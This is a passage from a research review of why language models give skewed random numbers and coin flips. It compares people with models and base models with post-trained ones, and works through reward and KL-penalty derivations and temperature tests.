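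Asking for lottery numbers combines the two situations, because one response contains several numbers and many people make the same request. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* covers newer models than the other studies of sequences. On 1 September 2026, the researchers asked for six numbers out of 49 in 200 separate calls to each of six services, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.5. The study reports that the answers were still concentrated.

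### Coin flips

Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, made the most detailed study of order. They used coin flips because psychologists have long given people the same task. They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, along with Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. These models are now old, and the results may not hold for current ones.

When asked for 20 fair flips at temperature 1, Llama 3.1 started with heads in 81% of its responses, GPT-4 in 89% and Qwen 2.5 in 94%. The other three models started with heads every time. After the first flip, the models switched between heads and tails too often. A fair coin switches an average of 3.5 times out of a possible seven in eight consecutive flips, but most models switched about five times. They rarely produced three heads in a row, and their eight-flip stretches contained four heads, or close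 to it, more often than expected by chance. GPT-3.5 was an exception, as it favoured tails at low temperatures and occasionally produced long runs.

The models' biases differed. Llama 3 began 638 of 655 sequences with H T H H, which a fair coin would produce at the start of an average of one in 16 sequences. After one heads, GPT-4 assigned a probability of 0.001 to another heads. Llama 3's probability of another heads rose from 0.49 after one heads to 0.74 after four in a row.

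Raising the temperature weakened these patterns but did not remove them. GPT-4 often alternated perfectly at temperature 0 and less rigidly at higher temperatures. At 1.5, however, 45% of GPT-4's responses were unusable, as were about 80% of those from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1. Van Koevering and Kleinberg discarded these and tried again, so their results at 1.5 cover only usable responses. Even at that temperature, Llama 3 began 40 of 49 sequences with H T H H.

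The format of the answer could reverse the bias towards switching. In a test of smaller models at temperature 1, Llama 3 8B switched 65% of the time when it wrote the flips with spaces between them, and 38% when it wrote them as one unbroken string. Llama 3.1 8B behaved almost identically. GPT-4 dropped from 68% to 60%. Tokenization could explain part of the difference, since a model can write two flips as a single token in an unbroken string. It can't explain all of it, because the bias towards switching also appeared with commas and with full words.

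### How people make random choices

People are also bad at these tasks. Ansari describes an experiment, published in 1976, in which the psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka asked 558 passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. Across this experiment and three earlier studies, 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7, nearly three times the 10% expected if all digits were equally likely. *A short note on number preference* describes the preference as established "at least in Europe and the USA", so it may not hold everywhere.

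Kubovy and Psotka wanted to know whether people prefer 7 itself or the way it looks among the alternatives. According to the writer Ian Leslie, only 17% chose 7 when the range was 6 to 15, and about the same share chose it when the researcher casually mentioned 7 as an example. When asked for a number in the twenties, 27.7% of 166 people chose 27, but only 15.5% of the 139 people asked for one in the seventies chose 77, which the researchers thought looked too obvious. They concluded that people try to give an answer that will seem spontaneous. They conjectured that 7 seems spontaneous because it is not at either end or in the middle of the range, and is not even or a multiple of 3.

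In *Heads or tails?*, Bar-Hillel, Peer and Acquisti (2014) found that about 80% of people in several existing data sets started an imagined sequence of coin flips with heads. They first attributed this to the word order in the phrase "heads or tails", but then found that small changes in the set-up could reverse the preference. Van Koevering and Kleinberg cite figures of 87% heads when the instructions name heads first and 67% when they name tails first. Naming tails first only weakens the bias, so the reversals may have come from other changes.

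People also switch too often in longer sequences. Van Koevering and Kleinberg, whose sources include a 2002 review by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, report that people switch about 60% of the time. People also avoid long runs and keep the totals too even. Researchers have found these habits under different instructions and at different levels of education, and some get stronger when people have to think about something else at the same time.

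### Many people asked once, one model asked many times

Put side by side, the figures suggest that models have human biases in a stronger form.

| Measure | Fair process | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing 7 from ten numbers | 10% | 28% | 90–100% |
| Heads on the first flip of a sequence | 50% | about 80% | 81–100% |
| Switching between neighbouring flips | 50% | about 60% | 65–68% |
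| Error in predicting the next flip | 0.25 | just above 0.24 | 0.149 (Llama 3), 0.248 (Llama 3.1) |

The model figures for choosing 7 come from a test, reported by Leslie, in which the consultancy Springboards asked GPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each for a number from 1 to 10. The switching rates are for GPT-4 and the two small Llama models when they separated the flips with spaces.

The first two rows aren't directly comparable, because surveys usually take one answer from each of many people, while model studies rerun one system from the same starting point. If 28% of people in a survey choose 7, each person might have a 28% chance of saying 7. Or each person might always give the same number if asked again with no memory of the earlier answer, and for 28% of them that number is 7. The survey results would be the same in both cases, even though each person in the second is completely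 predictable. A model that gives 7 in 90 of 100 calls is less varied than the crowd, but nobody knows whether it is less varied than one person, because people remember their last answer when asked again.

A closer match for a survey would take one answer from each of many models. If each of Ansari's 33 combinations of model and prompt format gave its most frequent number from 1 to 10 once, 85% of the answers would be 7, still far above 28%. However, these combinations are less independent than strangers on a street, because many of the models come from the same companies and the same model often appears with two prompt formats. The questions also differed slightly. Kubovy and Psotka asked for the first number from 0 to 9 that came to mind, while Ansari asked for a random number from 1 to 10.

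Sequences allow a fairer comparison between people and models. A person inventing 20 coin flips remembers the earlier ones, and a model can read them, so the switching rate measures a similar behaviour in both. People and models also differ least on this measure, with rates of 60% for people and 65–68% for models.

The prediction errors come from a regression that Van Koevering and Kleinberg fitted to predict the eighth flip from the previous seven. For a fair coin, the best prediction is always 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. Lower errors mean more predictable flips. Most of the models were more predictable than people on this measure, though Llama 3.1 was slightly less predictable. Combining data from many people can still make each of them look less predictable than they are, because one regression has to average over their different habits, while a regression for a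 single model only has to fit that model's habits.

### Whether models copy people

Like Coronado-Blázquez, Leslie traces the preference for 7 to human choices in the training text, and he adds that models exaggerate those choices. People and models both favour 7, start with heads and switch too often. These shared biases support the link to human text, because it would be surprising if people and models had developed all three separately.

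Beyond those broad similarities, the match is uneven. Ansari tested Kubovy and Psotka's explanation of the human choices on post-trained models. As the explanation predicts, the models almost never gave the first or last number in a range. They also preferred odd numbers, but this was clear only in the range 1 to 100, where 27 of 33 combinations showed the preference. They did not avoid the middle, and in the range 1 to 5 the middle number, 3, was usually the most common choice. The tests could not settle whether the models avoid multiples of 3, because in these ranges avoiding them looks almost the same as preferring primes.

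The explanation also doesn't mention that the models gave multiples of 10 almost no probability when choosing from 1 to 100. People may well avoid round numbers too, but the 1976 study doesn't show it, and Ansari had no human data for ranges that large. Popular belief holds that 17 is the usual human choice from 1 to 20. Whether or not that is true, 17 was the models' favourite in only two of the 33 combinations, while 14 was the favourite in 12.

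Coin flips show similar differences between people and models. When the instructions name tails first, people start with heads less often, but Qwen 2.5 did so more often (91%, up from 47%), as did Llama 3 (80%, up from 50%). Van Koevering and Kleinberg measured this at temperature 1.5, where many responses were unusable, so the exact figures are uncertain. The human research does not explain why Llama 3 would open with H T H H.

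If models had memorized human coin flips, those flips should appear in their training text. Van Koevering and Kleinberg searched about two million documents from four collections and found almost none. Most of the strings of the letters H and T were fragments of computer code, in which an H usually follows another H, so copying them would produce too little switching. The documents were only a tiny part of what companies train on, and the researchers looked for letters rather than for advice or jokes about randomness. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against memorized sequences than against human influence in general.

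A second test counts against memorization. When Van Koevering and Kleinberg gave models the first four or ten flips of a sequence the models had generated earlier, the continuations matched the original flips only about half the time, as expected by chance. However, the new flips tended to have similar proportions of repeats and switches to the old ones.

The models also switched too often when the prompt didn't mention coins. The rate was highest, at up to 80%, when the prompt asked them to assign 20 patients at random to a treatment or control group. In the medical text the researchers checked, sequences with two outcomes switched only 33% of the time. The researchers suspect that the models learned this pattern from phrases such as "every other patient", which describe balanced ways to divide people into groups. If so, the models learned it from human writing about fair procedures, without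 copying any sequence that a person had made up.

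## Token probabilities before and after post-training

A base model has already learned most of what it can about numbers and coins from human text, so comparing the base model with the assistant built from it helps separate the effects of that text from those of post-training.

### The first comparisons

In an early comparison, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, the pseudonymous AI researcher janus (2022) compared the token probabilities of OpenAI's original GPT-3 base model, davinci, with those of text-davinci-002, a later model that follows instructions. The prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100 and ended just before the number. davinci's distribution was fairly flat, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. On other prompts, text-davinci-002's top number was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10% to 70%. Small changes in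 wording rarely changed the top number, but an entirely different prompt often did.

An uneven distribution may be correct when the text could be a person's answer, because people choose unevenly and a good predictor of human text should match them. To remove the effect of people's habits, janus wrote prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die, so a good predictor should give every face the same probability. text-davinci-002 still gave an uneven distribution, with the most probability on the highest number.

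When the prompt looked like a session with a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002 produced fairly even probabilities, flatter than davinci's. The effect was much weaker when janus put the same code inside a chat. Post-training had not removed the model's ability to spread probability over a hundred numbers, but the model did not do so in the question-and-answer format.

In the post, janus originally blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to produce replies that the second scores highly. janus later added a correction after several sources said that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 this way. According to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), a reply to the post, OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on samples that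 people rated highly.

The reply also tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found that it did not share the preference for 97. Across four prompts, neither the base model nor the post-trained ones had consistently higher entropy. Two of those prompts imitated computer sessions, where janus had also found flat distributions, and text-davinci-002 mostly failed to give a number on another. The results are therefore weak evidence that RLHF does not cause collapse, but they show that a model can collapse without it.

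Commenters on the reply pointed out a problem that affects both posts. OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 from code-davinci-002, not davinci, so janus's comparison mixed the effect of post-training with the effect of changing the base model. Later studies avoided this by comparing each assistant with its own base model.

### Matched pairs

In their April 2026 study, Gu and colleagues asked two reasoning models and their base models for a digit from 0 to 9. They turned reasoning off and read the probabilities of the answer's first token. The distances below are calculated from their published probabilities.

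| Model | Share of most likely digit | Total variation distance from uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 14% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 66% | 0.77 |
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 14% | 0.11 |
| OLMo 3 7B, post-trained | 69% | 0.65 |

The post-trained Qwen3-8B gave 97% of its probability to two digits. In OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, post-training also reversed the ranking of 3 and 4. The probability of 3 rose from 13.2% to 69%, while the probability of 4 fell from 13.6% to 4%.

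In October 2026, Ansari compared 15 pairs of base and post-trained models, and the post-trained model was further from uniform in all 15. The largest changes were close to the maximum possible. For numbers from 1 to 30, the distance from uniform for Google's Gemma 3 4B was 0.135 before post-training and 0.966 after. A model that always gives the same number scores 0.967. When the reply began with "Answer:", the post-trained version gave 17 a probability of 1.000 to three decimal places.

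Ansari's pairs also show that post-training strengthened some habits and created others. Base models already gave the first and last numbers in a range only 0.30 to 0.60 times the probability of an average number in between, and post-training reduced that ratio almost to zero. Base models gave multiples of 10 between 0.92 and 1.12 times their fair share, compared with 0.12 times or less in post-trained models. The near-absence of round numbers from assistants' answers therefore comes from post-training, at least in these models. Post-training did not give the models a common favourite number, since the probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five.

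In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared Meta's base Llama 3.1 models, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four post-trained versions of each. They collected 1,500 answers per model to a request for an integer from 0 to 10. On a chi-square measure, the post-trained models were at least roughly ten times further from uniform than the base models. Meta's own post-trained version was the most biased and answered 7 most of the time. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing preference here.

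The larger models were not better. At 70 billion parameters, every version was further from uniform than its 8-billion counterpart, including the base.

West and Potts also asked for ten numbers in one response. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and fewer than one list in 600 has none. The base models' lists most often had three repeats, as fair lists do, while the lists from every post-trained version most often had none. Post-training therefore seems to cause much of the models' avoidance of repeats, at least for Llama 3.1.

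### Following the change through training

A flat distribution is correct only when the prompt asks for one. In July 2026, Jang and colleagues tested three pairs of 7- or 8-billion-parameter models from 2024 on five targets: a fair coin, a 70/30 split, an even choice from 1 to 5, and two uneven five-way splits. They made 200 calls per target and averaged the distances. The last two rows of the table are calculated for comparison.

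| Model or rule | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Picking evenly, whatever the request | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Always giving a most likely answer | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Post-trained Qwen2.5 scored the same as a program that always gives a most likely answer. The base models did much better, but their averages were slightly worse than that of a program that ignores the requested percentages and picks evenly. All three base models missed both uneven five-way targets by at least 0.30. On the 70/30 split, their distances were 0.03 to 0.15, compared with 0.20 for an even choice, so they did not ignore the percentages altogether. But much of their advantage came from spreading probability fairly evenly. Post-training did not always make results worse, since it reduced Llama's distance on the 70/30 split from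 0.15 to 0.02.

The Allen Institute publishes intermediate versions of its models, so Jang and colleagues could also follow one model, OLMo 2 7B, through its post-training.

| Stage | What the stage trains on | Mean distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Predicting text | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers to imitate | 0.321 |
| Direct preference optimization | Pairs of better and worse answers | 0.411 |
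| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Answers that a program can check | 0.442 |

The distance rose at every stage, and the first two stages added about the same amount. Each stage starts from the model that the previous one produced, so these figures don't measure the effect of applying preference optimization or reinforcement learning directly to a base model.

Jang and colleagues also tested whether more training of any kind would have the same effect. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba made by training the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions more tokens, mostly code, without turning it into an assistant. Its mean distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203 and much better than the assistant's 0.540. More training is therefore not enough to cause the problem, although they tested only one alternative to training on instructions.

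In their other test, Jang and colleagues changed the weights directly. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its post-trained version to get the update from post-training. They then scaled this update by different factors, some greater than one, added it to the base model, and used the same prompts each time.

| Share of update added | OLMo 2, base to supervised fine-tuning | Qwen2.5, base to assistant |
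|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 25% | 0.234 | 0.248 |
| 50% | 0.254 | 0.291 |
| 75% | 0.274 | 0.379 |
| 100% | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 125% | 0.410 | 0.519 |

Each addition increased the distance, except the first step for OLMo 2. This is the strongest evidence that the weight changes themselves cause the concentration. The earlier comparisons gave base models a few worked examples and put the assistants in a chat format, so part of the difference could have come from the prompts. For Qwen2.5, the full update gave a distance of 0.459 with the base model's prompt and 0.540 in the chat format, which suggests that the format accounts for about a quarter of the total gap.

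### Why rewards can concentrate a distribution

Suppose a model gives answer i with probability pᵢ, and training gives that answer a reward of rᵢ. Reinforcement learning tries to maximize the expected reward:

E[r] = Σ pᵢrᵢ

When each answer is scored separately, the expected reward is linear in the answer probabilities. If every number from 1 to 10 earns a reward of 1, a model that always answers 7 has the same expected reward as one that gives each number a tenth of the time. If one answer earns slightly more than the rest, always giving that answer maximizes expected reward.

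In practice, many training methods also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/p⁰ᵢ), where p⁰ᵢ is the starting model's probability for the answer. Training then maximizes

Σ pᵢrᵢ − β Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/p⁰ᵢ)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative for each pᵢ to zero gives

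rᵢ − β(ln(pᵢ/p⁰ᵢ) + 1) + λ = 0

The terms that are the same for every answer affect only the overall scale, so

pᵢ ∝ p⁰ᵢ × exp(rᵢ/β)

If all the rewards are equal, the exponential is the same for every answer and the starting distribution doesn't change. Small differences in reward can change it a lot. If one of 100 equally likely numbers gets a reward 0.5 higher than the others, and β = 0.1, its weight is multiplied by exp(5), or about 148, and its probability rises from 1% to 148/(148 + 99), or about 60%. A difference of 0.1 would raise it to only 2.7%, while a difference of 1 would raise it to 99.6%.

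The formula also shows how training could produce the logit gaps in post-trained models. The difference in reward between two answers, divided by β, adds to the gap between them in nats. With β = 0.1, two answers that start out equally likely end up 14 nats apart if their rewards differ by 1.4.

This solution describes where training would end if it reached the optimum. Before then, real training can favour one answer even when the rewards are tied. Without a KL penalty, and if training could adjust each logit separately, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to the logit of answer i would be pᵢ(rᵢ − E[r]). Suppose 7 has a probability of 0.2 and 3 has 0.1, both earn 1, and all other replies earn 0. The expected reward is 0.3, so the derivatives are 0.14 for 7 and 0.07 for 3. Training raises the logit of 7 twice as fast, and the gap between two equally good answers grows. *Expected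 Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure towards collapse to the expected-reward objective, and describes the KL penalty only as opposing that pressure.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines training in which valid answers receive a reward of 1 and invalid answers receive 0. In theory, the ideal result keeps the base model's variety and removes only the invalid answers, but a real network may be unable to reach that distribution. Suppose a base model spreads its answers evenly over 100 numbers but gives an invalid reply 1% of the time. Always answering 42 would raise the average reward by 0.01 and incur a penalty of about 4.6β, where β is the weight on departing from the base model. If the network can't remove the errors in any other way, always answering 42 scores better than the base model when β is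 below about 0.002. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction and does not establish that it happened to any particular assistant.

### Labellers and typical answers

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has asked readers to imagine working as a labeller, a person who writes or rates answers for training, and being given the prompt "give me a random number between 1 and 10". Whatever number the labeller writes is recorded in the training data as the answer. He adds that the same problem exists, less visibly, in every prompt without a unique correct answer.

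If many labellers each wrote a number and the model reproduced their answers in proportion, its biases would match theirs. People in the surveys chose 7 from ten digits about 28% of the time, so a model that imitated them perfectly would not answer 7 in 97% of calls. If the data contained only one or two examples of a labeller choosing a number, a model might learn just those numbers.

Training on preferences can turn raters' mild preference into a much stronger bias that no one asked for. A common method assumes that the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If raters chose 7 over any other number 60% of the time, its reward would be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 0.1 and ten numbers that start out equally likely, the formula above would give 7 a probability of about 86%.

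Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters have a general preference of this kind, which they call typicality bias. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so they may favour the more conventional of two equally good replies. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

r = r_true + α ln p⁰

plus a noise term. Here r_true is how good the reply really is, and α measures how much raters favour text that the base model finds likely. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had judged equally correct and checked whether the likelier reply got a higher rating for helpfulness. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which of two base models measured the likelihood. Putting this reward into the earlier solution gives

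p ∝ (p⁰)^γ × exp(r_true/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training raises their base probabilities to the power γ. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ would be 6.7, and an answer twice as likely as another in the base model would become about 100 times as likely. The calculation assumes that the helpfulness ratings and the training reward have the same scale, so it illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate for a real model.

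Other evidence suggests that raters undervalue unusual text. In a small poetry contest that West and Potts ran, the base model won every prize for originality, but raters preferred pleasant poems to original ones overall.

The theory fits Llama 3.1, where 7 was the most common answer before and after post-training, but it fits other results badly. Raising probabilities to a power makes a distribution steeper but never changes the order of the answers, so it can't explain why 3 became more likely than 4 in OLMo 3. Nor can it explain why post-trained models avoid multiples of 10 when their base models chose them about as often as chance would predict. Raters may find 50 less convincing than 47 as a random number, but that preference would be specific to random numbers rather than a general preference for typical text.

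### Bias without rewards

The reward explanations cover how post-training sharpens or tilts a base model's distribution, but not why that distribution is uneven to begin with. The slight preference for 7 in Llama 3.1 and the avoidance of endpoints in Ansari's base models must have come from the pretraining text or from how the network learned from it. Human choices in that text are the obvious candidate for both.

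Models also collapse when their post-training doesn't include RLHF. Mistral describes the post-training of its 7B v0.3 model as supervised fine-tuning, but the model's mean distance from the targets in Jang and colleagues' tests more than doubled. OLMo 2 also got worse during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences or rewards. Of the post-trained models that West and Potts tested, the version of Llama 3.1 with only supervised fine-tuning was the least biased, but it was still much further from uniform than the base model.

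Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match its examples, including their variety. If the examples contained every number equally often, the best fit would be a uniform distribution. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to reduce variety. Depending on the model and the data, it could leave answers too similar or too varied, or it could reduce either problem.

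The cause is therefore more likely to be the examples that companies use in post-training. Most instructions call for the best answer rather than a random draw from several possible ones. A model that is 80% sure of a fact should say "probably" every time, not "yes" in 80% of calls and "no" in the rest. Thousands of examples like this could teach a model to consistently give the most likely answer, and it might then do the same when the prompt asks for a 70/30 split. GPT-4o fits this pattern because it chose whichever option had the larger percentage. The explanation also accounts for Qwen2.5-Coder, which had more training but not of this kind. This is still a hypothesis, because none of these studies changed the share of such examples and measured the effect.

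Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model human raters' preferences without reinforcement learning. OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on samples that raters had scored highly. If the raters favoured certain kinds of answer, the model would have learned to favour them too.

### What the small models leave open

Most of the matched pairs are small models. Companies rarely release the base versions of their largest models, so researchers can't repeat these comparisons on the assistants most people use. West and Potts's results at 70 billion parameters suggest that size alone does not remove the bias, but they come from one base model released in 2024. Jang and colleagues found a similar bias in several much larger assistants but couldn't compare them with their base versions.

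GPT-5.4's draws were far more even than GPT-4o's, although OpenAI post-trained both. OpenAI may have changed the training data, the rewards or the base model, and an outside researcher can't tell which. The small model pairs support the claim that common post-training methods concentrate random choices, but they don't show whether all post-training must do so, or by how much. None of these comparisons includes a model from the second half of 2026.

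These comparisons also don't show which part of post-training changes the probabilities. Finding out would require training copies of one base model with different combinations of examples, preferences and rewards. Gu and colleagues' measurements also apply only with reasoning turned off.

### Why temperature does not restore the base model

Temperature never changes the ranking of the answers, so it can't put 4 back ahead of 3 in OLMo 3. But where post-training only made a distribution steeper, a higher temperature should undo the change. In the formula from *Verbalized Sampling*, setting the temperature to γ would restore the base model's proportions among equally good answers. That setting would also make useless tokens more likely. With γ = 6.7, a token that training had pushed down by 20 nats would be down by only 3.

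West and Potts tested this on the 8-billion-parameter models. They raised each post-trained model's temperature, up to 3, until its token distribution had at least as much entropy as the base model's. Even then, the numbers were further from uniform than the base model's in every case. Much of the extra entropy came from tokens that were not valid answers. janus had seen something similar in text-davinci-002's prose. At a temperature of 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense, although the model's usual answer remained highly likely until it did.

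Even for a single model, the temperature needed to produce the requested distribution depends on the request. Jang and colleagues measured GPT-4o's logit gaps on several targets. For a 50/30/20 split, the gap between the top two answers was 3.75 nats, and a temperature of about 7 would give those two the right ratio. For a 70/30 split, the required temperature was about 17. For a five-way split starting with 40% and 30%, the gap was over 16 nats, requiring a temperature of at least 56. When the prompt asked for 1 and 5 equally often, the gap was 9.21 nats, and no finite temperature could make their probabilities equal.

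Gu and colleagues tested Qwen3 models at temperatures from 0 to 2 and separately varied the top-p and top-k limits. Every setting failed their goodness-of-fit tests. The best result, for the normal distribution at a temperature of 1.8, had a p-value of about 7 × 10⁻⁸. When they raised the temperature further, up to 10, the models still failed, often left out the box that the prompt required around the answer, and produced more extremely large numbers.

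## Describing a distribution and drawing from it

No temperature made these models' draws match the requested distribution, but many of the models can write it out correctly. Several studies have tested both abilities on the same model with the same target.

### Ten prompts and five targets

In July 2026, Jang and colleagues tried ten kinds of prompt on GPT-4o. They used the five targets from their comparison of base and post-trained models: an even choice from 1 to 5, a fair coin, a 70/30 split and two uneven five-way splits. Eight of the prompts were for a single draw, and the researchers ran each of these 200 times per target. The other two were for the whole distribution in one reply, either as a list of 20 example values or as probabilities. The table gives the total variation distance from the target, averaged over the five targets.

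| What the prompt does | Mean distance |
|---|---|
| Asks for one draw, with no further help | 0.52 |
| Reports how skewed the model's earlier draws were | 0.47 |
| Apologizes for unclear instructions and restates the target | 0.48 |
| Describes the skew as the behaviour of "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| Names the problem of collapse and tells the model to counteract it | 0.52 |
| Shows 20 example draws in the right proportions | 0.50 |
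| Gives four reasoning steps to follow silently | 0.43 |
| Gives an algorithm for turning a random number into a draw | 0.48 |
| Asks for a list of 20 values | 0.03 |
| Asks for the probabilities | 0.03 |

The plain request scored almost as badly as a program that always gives a most likely answer, which would score 0.54. The extra instructions helped little. Only two of the 40 combinations of target and single-draw prompt had a distance below 0.20. Both kinds of description stayed within 0.05 of every target.

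The written probabilities may have been even more accurate than their score of 0.03 suggests. GPT-4o wrote them once, at temperature 0, and a random-number generator made 200 draws from them. Even with perfect probabilities, 200 draws would miss these targets by about 0.04 on average, so the score is consistent with an exact description.

For the 70/30 split, GPT-4o's results look like this side by side:

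| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Target distribution | 70% | 30% |
| Described distribution | 70% | 30% |
| Token distribution | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |
| Empirical distribution (200 draws) | 100% | 0% |

### Why a list counts as a description

Jang and colleagues treat GPT-4o's lists of 20 values as descriptions of the target distribution rather than as 20 draws from it, because the model put the values in nearly the same order in all ten lists for each target. Independent draws would come out in a different order each time. The model's coin flips mostly alternated, and in one five-way split it grouped equal values together. It seems to have turned the percentages into counts and written each value that many times.

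The problem returned when the lists were short. On four of the targets, the distance from the target was 0.30 to 0.60 when the prompt asked for a list of one value, but at most 0.20 for five values and at most 0.08 for 20. But a fixed sequence can't explain all of these results. If GPT-4o always wrote the same pair for the 70/30 split, A's share would be 0%, 50% or 100%. The pooled pairs came within 0.06 of the target, so the model must have written different pairs in different calls.

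Jang and colleagues repeated the single draws and the lists of 20 with five more models. These averages come from their results for each target.

| Model | Single draws | Lists of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.39 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 matched all five targets exactly when they listed 200 values for each. A fair coin gives exactly 100 heads in 200 flips only about 6% of the time, so exact matches on five targets suggest that these models were counting too. GPT-5.4 had the best single draws, but choosing evenly among the options, regardless of the distribution requested, would have scored 0.18. These models all predate the second half of 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

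### When the prompt does not state the distribution

One objection to all of these results is that the prompt states the percentages, so a model can describe the target by copying them. A better test of knowledge would leave the distribution out of the prompt.

Jang and colleagues compared describing a distribution with drawing from it, using 100 five-option opinion questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. To simulate a survey, they wrote profiles of 100 invented respondents, with each one's race, sex, age, education, income and party. GPT-4o answered every question once as each respondent, and the researchers pooled the answers. In a separate call for each question, they left out the profiles and asked GPT-4o to estimate how the population had answered. The described distributions were 0.22 from the real results on average, compared with 0.46 for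 the pooled answers.

The researchers tested whether the pooled answers did badly because the invented respondents differed from the people Pew had surveyed. They built new profiles from people who had answered each question. The distance was 0.484, slightly worse than before, though the difference could be due to chance.

Descriptions were also more accurate on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, with a distance of 0.339 against 0.494 for the pooled answers. This selection puts descriptions at a disadvantage, which makes the result more convincing. Across all 100 questions, the error in the description had almost no correlation with the error in the pooled answers. Collapse onto a single answer explains this better than ignorance of the distribution does, since GPT-4o never varied its answer on 57 of the 100 repeated question-and-respondent pairs.

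Copying from the prompt can't explain the survey results, but GPT-4o may have memorized some of the figures, because Pew publishes its results and they could be in the training text. Memorization would count as knowledge of the distribution, but it would not show that the model could estimate opinions nobody has published.

The two methods also set different tasks, since one asks about a population and the other about individuals. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, removed this difference. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B the same profiles and asked for either one answer or a probability for each possible answer. They compared the pooled results with real surveys using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. On American attitudes, the divergence was 0.011 to 0.023 for the probabilities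 and 0.056 to 0.090 for the single answers. The probabilities were also closer to the real results on a survey of values in 63 countries, although most of Llama 3.1 8B's replies there were unusable.

A model's answers can match the population overall and still contain large errors about the people in it. Chen and colleagues found that political views explained up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers about confidence in banks, compared with about 1.5% in the real American data. None of the models predicted individual respondents' answers better than a lookup table of what people with similar demographics usually say.

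Even with matching profiles, a prompt for one answer is not clearly a request for a random draw. If 60% of people with the same profile would say yes, "yes" is the best guess for each of them, but pooling those guesses gives 100% yes. This makes the simulated survey inaccurate, but it does not show that the model disobeyed the prompt. Jang and colleagues' tests with stated percentages avoid this problem because their prompts explicitly request random draws, but the tests are open to the objection about copying.

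### Earlier and parallel tests

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, came closer to avoiding both problems. They asked models to simulate the opinions of groups such as Democrats or women, either by describing the distribution or by writing 30 draws from it in one reply. For three models, they also measured the probabilities the models assigned to the answer tokens. The distances below are averages over political surveys, international surveys and people's interest in books.

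| Model | Described distribution | List of 30 draws | Token distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Every model did best when describing the distribution. The token distributions were further from the human results than an even spread over the options, at 0.363. The gap between describing and listing is harder to interpret, because even 30 perfect draws would miss the true distribution by 0.115 on average. Some prompts also included real results from five similar questions, which made the task easier.

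Meister and colleagues gave people the same task for two of the three sets of questions. People's estimates were 0.250 from the true distributions, while GPT-4's descriptions were closer, at 0.204. The models' descriptions were therefore about as accurate as people's typical estimates of other groups' opinions, which are useful but far from exact.

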